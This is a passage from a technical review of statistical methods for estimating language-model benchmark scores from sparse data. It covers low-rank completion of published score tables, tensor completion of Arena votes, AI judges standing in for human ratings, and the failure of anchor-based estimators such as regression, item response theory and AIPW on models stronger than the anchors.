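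In tests of what makes a score hard to predict, errors were larger for benchmarks with few scores, widely spread scores or no other closely correlated benchmark. They were also larger for weaker models, models without reasoning, and models with few scores or no close peer. Removing all other models from the same developer had no clear effect, although the result for percentage error was close to significant (p = 0.011, with a threshold of 0.01).

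### The scores nobody published

All of these tests can measure error only on published scores, because they work by hiding a known score and predicting it. The error on the table's 8,568 gaps is therefore unknown.

The error on scores that are actually missing is probably larger than 4.6 points, even if no developer has held back a bad result. Most of the scores hidden for testing belong to popular models and benchmarks, because those have the most published scores. The real gaps are concentrated among less popular models and benchmarks, where predictions have less data to draw on and, in the tests above, were less accurate. Developers also report newer models on different benchmarks from older ones, so many gaps pair an old model with a new benchmark, or the reverse, and few comparable pairs have a score.

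If developers leave out disappointing results, predictions for the missing scores will also tend to be too high, for the reasons given earlier. The conformal intervals don't account for this bias because their width is based on errors on published scores.

The direct remedy is to pick some gaps at random and run those benchmarks. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average error over 100 randomly chosen gaps would have a standard error of 1 point, small enough to reveal a bias of 3 or 4 points. But filling each gap means running a whole benchmark, which could be expensive, and some older models may no longer be available. A partial check without new runs is possible because the published data list the source of each score. One could predict independent leaderboard scores from the scores developers announced and see whether the predictions are too high. This check is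 only partial because the models on leaderboards are also selected, though not for the same reasons.

### Mixed settings and near-copies

The published scores in the table come from runs with different prompts, amounts of reasoning and grading software. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work showing that random variation between runs can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and different testing software by more than 5. Part of the median error of 4.6 points may therefore come from inconsistency in the published scores rather than a failure of the low-rank pattern. BenchPress predicts roughly what a developer or leaderboard would report, which may differ from what a user would measure under fixed conditions. The lower error on HELM fits this explanation, but it could also be lower because the HELM table is much fuller, with 57% of its entries present.

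Near-copies of a model or benchmark make the predictions look better than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged most variants of the same model or benchmark, but their list of benchmarks still includes three forms of Humanity's Last Exam (complete, text only and with tools) and two forms of the coding test Aider Polyglot. Scores on LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects, two tests of whether models make up facts, have a correlation of 0.997. Predicting one form of a test from another is useful, but it doesn't show that the method can predict a different kind of test.

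Other high correlations are accidents of small samples. GDPval, which tests models on professional tasks, has a correlation of 0.99 with the search test WideSearch, but only five models, all leading ones, have scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against inferring a real connection from such pairs.

### Votes between pairs of models

Public data also includes votes. On the Arena website, users submit a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Popular models and topics get far more votes. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, treat the votes as incomplete evidence about a hidden table of abilities, with a row for each model and a column for each category of task. A tensor extends such a table to further dimensions, such as language or type of user.

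If $t_{ac}$ is the ability of model *a* in category *c*, the chance that it beats model *b* there is

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t_{ac}-t_{bc})}} .$$

Two models with equal ability in a category are equally likely to win a vote, and a model whose ability is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning. These chances depend only on the difference in ability, so adding the same amount to every model's ability in a category doesn't change them. Li and colleagues therefore make the abilities in each category add up to zero. They also assume that the table has low rank, so votes on coding can help to estimate a model's ability in mathematics.

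A low-rank fit alone is biased and has no valid margin of error. Li and colleagues fit the table on part of the votes and use the prediction errors on the rest to correct it, much as CollabEval corrects an average. They propose two versions of the correction. The efficient version accounts for how often each matchup occurs and how informative its votes are. A vote between equal models is more informative than one with an obvious winner. In theory this version gives the narrowest intervals, but it may need many more votes when the data is very uneven. The reweighted version gives rare matchups more weight and puts all votes on a common scale of information, which makes it more robust but noisier.

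They tested both methods on 81,150 Arena votes between 30 models in ten categories. The largest category had about seven times as many votes as the smallest. The reference was a separate fit for each category using all the votes, while the methods used only 20% of the votes in each of 500 trials. The table shows the results for the chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 in mathematics, which was 65.2% in the reference.

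| Method | Standard deviation of the estimates | Typical standard error reported | 95% intervals containing the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each category | 5.5 points | 6.1 points | 95.4% |
| Low rank, reweighted | 11.5 points | 17.0 points | 98.6% |
| Low rank, efficient | 4.7 points | 5.2 points | 95.4% |

The efficient version needs about 27% fewer votes than separate fits for the same precision. Its 95% interval still runs from about 55% to 75%, even with about 16,000 votes per trial across all models and categories. The reweighted version was twice as noisy as using no low-rank pattern. Low rank matters more when votes are scarcer. In a simulation with 200 models, 200 categories and about 300 votes per category, separate fits had nearly ten times the error of a low-rank fit. The Arena test is slightly easier than real use because each sample of votes is part of the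 data that produced the reference.

Unlike BenchPress, this method gives intervals for specific comparisons and explicitly accounts for uneven sampling. But the guarantee for the reweighted version requires every matchup in every category to have a reasonable chance of occurring, which fails for two models never on the site together. If the chances are unknown, the evaluator must estimate them, for instance by assuming that the category doesn't affect which models appear. For a table of published scores, the evaluator would need the chance that a developer publishes each result, which may depend on the result itself.

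### Automatic ratings in place of missing human ones

Sometimes the replies exist and only the human ratings are missing. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, have AI judges rate the replies and use a small number of human ratings to learn how people's preferences relate to those of the judges. Their table has three dimensions: models, prompts and raters. The rating that rater *r* gives model *m* on prompt *p* depends on

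$$\psi_{mpr}=\sum_{l=1}^{L} \theta_{ml}\,a_{pl}\,\gamma_{rl},$$

where each *l* stands for a skill. The three factors are how good the model is at that skill, how much the prompt calls for it, and how much the rater cares about it. People count as one more rater.

The first stage of fitting uses the AI judges' ratings to estimate the numbers for the models, prompts and judges. The second stage keeps these fixed and uses the human ratings to estimate only the human rater's numbers. BigGen Bench, one of three test sets, has 2,780 human ratings of four models' replies to 695 prompts. If a tenth of these are used, the 278 ratings are needed to estimate only 14 numbers, one for each of ten skills and four for the boundaries between the five rating levels. Without the judges, the same ratings would also be needed to estimate ten numbers for every prompt, or 6,950 in total.

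On all three test sets, Maia Polo and colleagues predicted human ratings better than methods that used human ratings alone. A tenth of the ratings was enough to find differences that an overall average would hide. For example, the image generators Imagen and SDXL were indistinguishable on one category of prompts, but Imagen was clearly worse on another. Using all the human votes on Arena prompts, the researchers estimated that Llama 3.3 70B was better than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 7.8% of prompts. Most of those prompts had never been used to compare the two models, so this estimate depends heavily on the low-rank pattern.

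The standard intervals are calculated as if the numbers from the first stage were exact. In simulations with 100 prompts and 100 human ratings, 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. With 500 of each, coverage fell to between 85% and 92%. More human ratings made the intervals narrower but did not reduce the errors left over from the first stage. Repeating both stages on simulated data restored coverage to between 93% and 99%, but made the intervals 15% to 24% wider.

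The method works only if some combination of the judges' ratings is informative about human preferences. Judges can share a bias as long as they differ enough in other ways, but the method fails if they are nearly identical and all disagree with people. It saves only the cost of human grading and, unlike BenchPress, cannot fill in the score for a benchmark that a developer never ran.

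## Tests on models stronger than those already measured

People often evaluate a new model because it may be better than the existing ones, so the table may contain no model like it. Most of the tests described so far did not cover this case, because the models whose results were hidden had close equals in the table. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared the two cases directly. They gathered question-by-question results on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each, and tested 11 ways of estimating a target model's average score from 50 questions. The anchor models had answered every question.

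### The same methods on similar and stronger models

For the test on similar models, Zhang and colleagues drew three-quarters of the models at random as anchors and used the rest as targets. For the test on stronger models, the weakest half served as anchors and the top 30% as targets. They repeated each test 100 times. The table shows the average error in percentage points for eight of the methods.

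| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| The same, best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory plus weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
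| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The second method in the table draws 50 questions at random and uses ridge regression to find a weight for each, so that the weighted answers of the anchor models match their known averages. It then applies the same weights to the target's answers. On similar models, its error was on average 37% lower than that of the sample mean. Only the version that searches through 10,000 samples did better, with a 42% reduction, so careful selection of questions added little to the regression.

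On stronger models, the regression and low-rank completion were both about three times as far off as the sample mean. Running more questions hardly helped. With 200 questions, the sample mean was off by 2.0 points and completion by 9.3, so most of completion's error was bias rather than noise. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the sample mean. The two based on item response theory came closest, perhaps because they can estimate a model's ability as higher than that of every anchor.

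On stronger models, the sample mean beat every other method when it got twice as many questions. It was off by 3.1 points with 100 questions, while the best method with 50 was off by 4.0. Zhang and colleagues write that this also holds on similar models, but their own averages don't support that. On those models, the sample mean of 100 questions was off by 3.3 points, while regression on 50 was off by 2.9.

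The test on stronger models is also harder than most real evaluations because it leaves out the fifth of the models that lie between the anchors and the targets. An evaluator would normally have results for some of those models.

### Questions that every anchor model fails

A small invented example shows how the bias arises.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 | Average |
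|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Anchor B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Anchor C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| New model | ? | 1 | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |

Suppose the new model would pass all three inputs it hasn't run on, so its true average is 83%. Its sample mean is 67%. A regression fitted to the anchors gives inputs 4 and 5 no weight, because all the anchors got the same result on each. The new model's success on input 4, which no anchor passed, therefore doesn't affect the estimate. Only input 2 does. The new model passed it, and the anchors that passed it average 42%, so the new model's estimate is 42%.

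Completion has the same problem with input 6. Every measured response in that column is 0, so a penalised factorisation without offsets gives the input a vector of zeros and predicts 0 for every model, even a very strong one. Offsets can raise the prediction, but only by the same amount for every input with the same measured responses. In item response theory, the difficulty of input 6 must be well above the ability of anchor C, but we can't tell from the anchors' answers how far above. The input could be just too hard for C, or too hard for any model.

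The anchors have identical results on inputs 4, 5 and 6, but the new model passes 4 and fails 5, so the table gives no basis for deciding which of the two input 6 resembles. Adding anchors of the same strength would only add zeros. On a multiple-choice test with four options, weak models guess correctly on about a quarter of the questions they can't solve, so the columns contain some 1s, but these are random and don't help predict which questions a stronger model can solve.

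### A correction that limits the damage

Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) beat the sample mean on stronger models. Statisticians developed it for missing data, and Zhang and colleagues were the first to apply it to this problem. It also uses ridge regression, but in the other direction. For each target, it learns from the 50 measured questions how the target's answers depend on the anchors' answers to the same questions, and uses this to predict the target's other answers. It combines these predictions with the sample mean as the bias-corrected estimator of Fisch and colleagues does with a weight of 1, and it too falls back to the sample mean when the predictions are uninformative. "Inverse propensity" means dividing by the probability that a question was measured, which is the same for every question under uniform random sampling, so all questions count equally.

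Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and every anchor failed the same 300. A new model would pass 150 of those and 600 of the other 700, so its true average is 75%. A predictor based on the anchors gives 0 for the 300 hard questions and is right on average for the rest, so its predictions average 60%. A random sample of 100 questions contains about 30 of the hard ones, and the model passes about 15 of them. The predictions on the sample are about 15 points too low, and adding that difference to 60% gives an estimate of about 75%. But the predictions don't indicate which hard questions the model passes, so they can't reduce the sampling noise from those questions.

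In the test on stronger models, AIPW had a lower error than the sample mean on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the average reduction was 12.6%, compared with 30.4% on similar models. Since the error of a sample mean shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the sample mean would need roughly 1.3 and 2 times as many questions, respectively, to match AIPW. By the variance formula used earlier for CollabEval, the correlation between predicted and true answers would have fallen from about 0.7 to about 0.5. With 200 questions per target, the reductions were smaller, at 2.3% and 12.4%, partly because 200 questions are a large share of a small benchmark, which leaves little to predict.

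Zhang and colleagues then measured how the error depends on the similarity between a target and the anchors. For two models, they compare the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the share expected by chance from their accuracies, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two unrelated models that each get 80% right would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues averaged this similarity over all the anchors. They also divided each target's error by the standard deviation of its marks, because scores near 0% or 100% are easier for any method to estimate. For almost every method except the sample mean, targets less similar to the anchors had larger errors.

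On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images had a lower average error than the sample mean with 100, but it too did worse on the models least like the anchors.

### Choosing questions by regression

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) repeated this comparison in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* with a better way of choosing questions. They treat each question as a possible input to a regression that predicts the full score. Their method first picks the question whose answers give the most information about the anchors' overall scores. At each later step, it adds the question with the highest ratio of this information to overlap with the questions already chosen. The regression uses pairs of questions as well as single ones, since passing two particular questions may be more informative than the sum of the two results.

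The table shows the average error in points with 30 anchors and 10% of the questions. It covers seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, except in the last column, which covers six.

| Method | Similar models | Top 30%, anchors from weakest half | Top 30%, anchors from weakest 70% | Model family not among the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions plus regression | 1.54 | 10.54 | 7.58 | 1.50 |
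| Item response theory plus weighted average | 1.85 | 3.67 | 3.43 | 2.08 |
| Sample mean | 2.80 | 3.12 | 3.15 | 2.68 |
| AIPW | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.85 | 2.46 |

On similar models, the new method had slightly more than half the error of the sample mean and put 8% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the sample mean. On stronger models, the sample mean did better than every structured method except AIPW. AIPW's lead was small, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped.

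The new method ranked 24% of pairs of stronger models in the wrong order when its anchor questions were chosen using the weakest half of the models. It tends to choose anchors of medium difficulty, and Bowyer and colleagues warn that a much better model may answer all of them correctly. Two models that do so get the same estimate, even if one is far better on the remaining questions.

The last column suggests that the failure is caused by the models' greater strength rather than by their coming from an unfamiliar family. For that test, Bowyer and colleagues removed a whole model family, such as Qwen or Llama, from the anchors, and the errors hardly changed. Models in a new family may still pass and fail much the same questions as models of similar strength from other developers.

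*Zipbench* (2026) reports a more favourable result for stronger models. Its method built a small question set from models in the lowest 75% of the accuracy range, then estimated the scores of stronger ones with an average error of 3.2 points. The error was 3.9 points for tinyBenchmarks, the source of the item response methods above, and 8.7 for Anchor Points. This test is easier than that of Zhang and colleagues because the strongest anchor models are close in accuracy to the weakest targets. The comparison also leaves out the sample mean, which is the average score on a random sample of questions. In a similar test by Bowyer and colleagues, with anchors from the weakest 70% of models, the sample mean was off by 3.15 points. The two studies used different data, but an error of 3.2 points doesn't establish an advantage over a random sample.

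### Predicting later releases

BenchPress, which fills gaps in a table of published benchmark scores, did better on new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested it on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, roughly during 2025. For each model, they fitted BenchPress using only earlier releases, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

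These figures somewhat understate the error because, as in the search for the best five benchmarks, the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. For a model with 30 published scores, the reported median is the 40th percentile of the actual prediction errors when five scores are revealed and the 25th when ten are. Part of the improvement from five to ten scores therefore comes from this way of counting. The figures also leave out scores the method could not predict, presumably including those on benchmarks too new to have earlier results.

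Even so, an error of around five points is far from the failure that Zhang and colleagues found. One reason is that the two studies predict different things. A whole benchmark rarely has a score of zero for every earlier model, so the table usually shows how its scores rise as models improve. Suppose three old models scored 40%, 50% and 60% on one benchmark and 13%, 18% and 25% on a harder one. On the logit scale, each model's second score is about 1.5 below its first. If a new model scores 80% on the easier benchmark, the same relation predicts 47% on the harder one, nearly twice the old models' highest score. The prediction may be wrong if the relation changes, but it is based on a trend in the data, which a column of zeros can't provide.

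The new models were also closer to the known ones. Each of the 27 was predicted from a table that included everything released before it, and a later release need not be stronger than earlier ones. For a small, cheap model, the table may well contain several models of about the same strength. The same applies to some of the earlier evidence, such as the tests of FAQ on 2,200 newer models.

Finally, the baselines differ. BenchPress can't be compared with a sample mean, because the average of five benchmark scores doesn't estimate the score on a sixth benchmark. A fair baseline would be the benchmark's average among recent models, or the score of the most similar earlier model, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos report no such comparison for the 27 releases. Their result shows that predictions for new models can be fairly accurate, but not how much of that accuracy comes from the low-rank pattern.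 The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. A five-point error may be good enough to decide which benchmarks to run next, while a sample mean from 200 questions on a single benchmark is already accurate to about two points.

### Predicting from stored responses

A column of wrong answers may still contain information if the evaluator has kept the text of the answers. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) uses the text of earlier models' responses instead of only their marks. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, so that similar responses have similar lists. The method measures the distance between each pair of models' responses to the same questions, then places the models in an eight-dimensional space that preserves these distances as well as possible. A linear regression then predicts a model's full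 score from its position. An extended version averages this prediction with the sample mean and an item response estimate.

The tests covered four tasks with up to 95 models, always leaving out the target model's whole family. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, the extended version was off by 5.0 points with 16 questions, compared with 9.6 for the sample mean. With one question, the errors were 8.9 and 46.2 points, respectively. But the sample mean of one question is a very weak baseline, since guessing the average score of the known models, without running the new model at all, gave an error of 9.3 points.

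The advantage also shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 64 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, the extended version was off by 4.2 points and the sample mean by 3.9. On the other three tasks, the extended version was still more accurate with 64 questions.

These results come from leaving out a model family, the milder test that hardly affected the method of Bowyer and colleagues, so they don't show what happens with stronger models. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that a version based on the nearest known models can never predict a score above the highest score among those models. The linear regression has no such ceiling, but it has to extrapolate beyond the models it was fitted to. Helm and colleagues argue that this matters less in practice, because most evaluators test models below the frontier or check that a change hasn't made a model worse. That defence is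 reasonable for those uses, but it doesn't help a developer whose new model is the strongest so far.

The method also requires every model to have answered the same questions, so it cannot be used on a table where each model answered its own random subset of questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) removes this requirement by comparing models through responses to different questions. It treats estimating a new model's score from a few responses as the same problem as filling in missing scores for whole tasks.

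### Refreshing the anchor models

One response to the failure on stronger models is to keep adding recent, strong models to the anchors. To test whether recency matters, Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided their 84 models into thirds by release date and predicted the remaining scores of the newest third from three known scores per model. The errors were lower when they fitted the pattern to the middle third than to the oldest (p = 0.002).

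Stronger anchors may not be enough if they are still weaker than the targets. When Bowyer and colleagues drew anchors from the weakest 70% of models instead of the weakest half, the strongest anchors were almost as strong as the targets, but their method's error fell only from 10.5 to 7.6 points, compared with 1.5 when the anchors covered the targets' own range. An evaluator using this kind of regression therefore needs anchors about as strong as the target, and none exist for the first model at a new level. The evaluator has to run that model in full or estimate its score from a random sample. Once it has been run in full, it can serve as an anchor for later models.

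Running a new anchor model on every question reduces the total number of answers needed only if enough models follow it. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a developer runs each new version of a model on 100 of them and applies AIPW. With anchors similar to the new version, those 100 answers give about the same precision as 200 in a plain sample mean. With weaker anchors, where AIPW is equivalent to having only 1.3 times the data, the developer would need 154 answers for the same precision. A new anchor therefore saves 54 answers per version and makes up for its own 1,000 after 19 versions. This assumes that one new anchor is enough to restore the full gain, which nobody has tested. A new anchor is easier to justify if the developer needs the exact score of one version anyway, or if a public leaderboard has already run a similar model on every question.

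New anchors should be added to the old ones rather than replace them, since Fisch and colleagues got slightly better results from randomly chosen anchors than from the highest-scoring ones. A method can then give more weight to the anchors that resemble the target. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* does this by running each target on ten common questions, selecting the known models whose answers are most similar, and using those models to choose the remaining questions. With 20 to 40 questions in total, its average error was 31.4% lower than the best competing methods' error. However, the models were split at random, and if a target is stronger than every anchor, even the most similar anchors may all fail the same hard questions.

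The target's answers can show when the anchors have become too weak. If the target passes many questions that every anchor failed, the predictions on the measured questions will be too low on average, as in the example with 300 hard questions. This check requires a random sample, because a set chosen to separate the anchors leaves out the questions they all failed, which are the ones that would distinguish a stronger model from the anchors.
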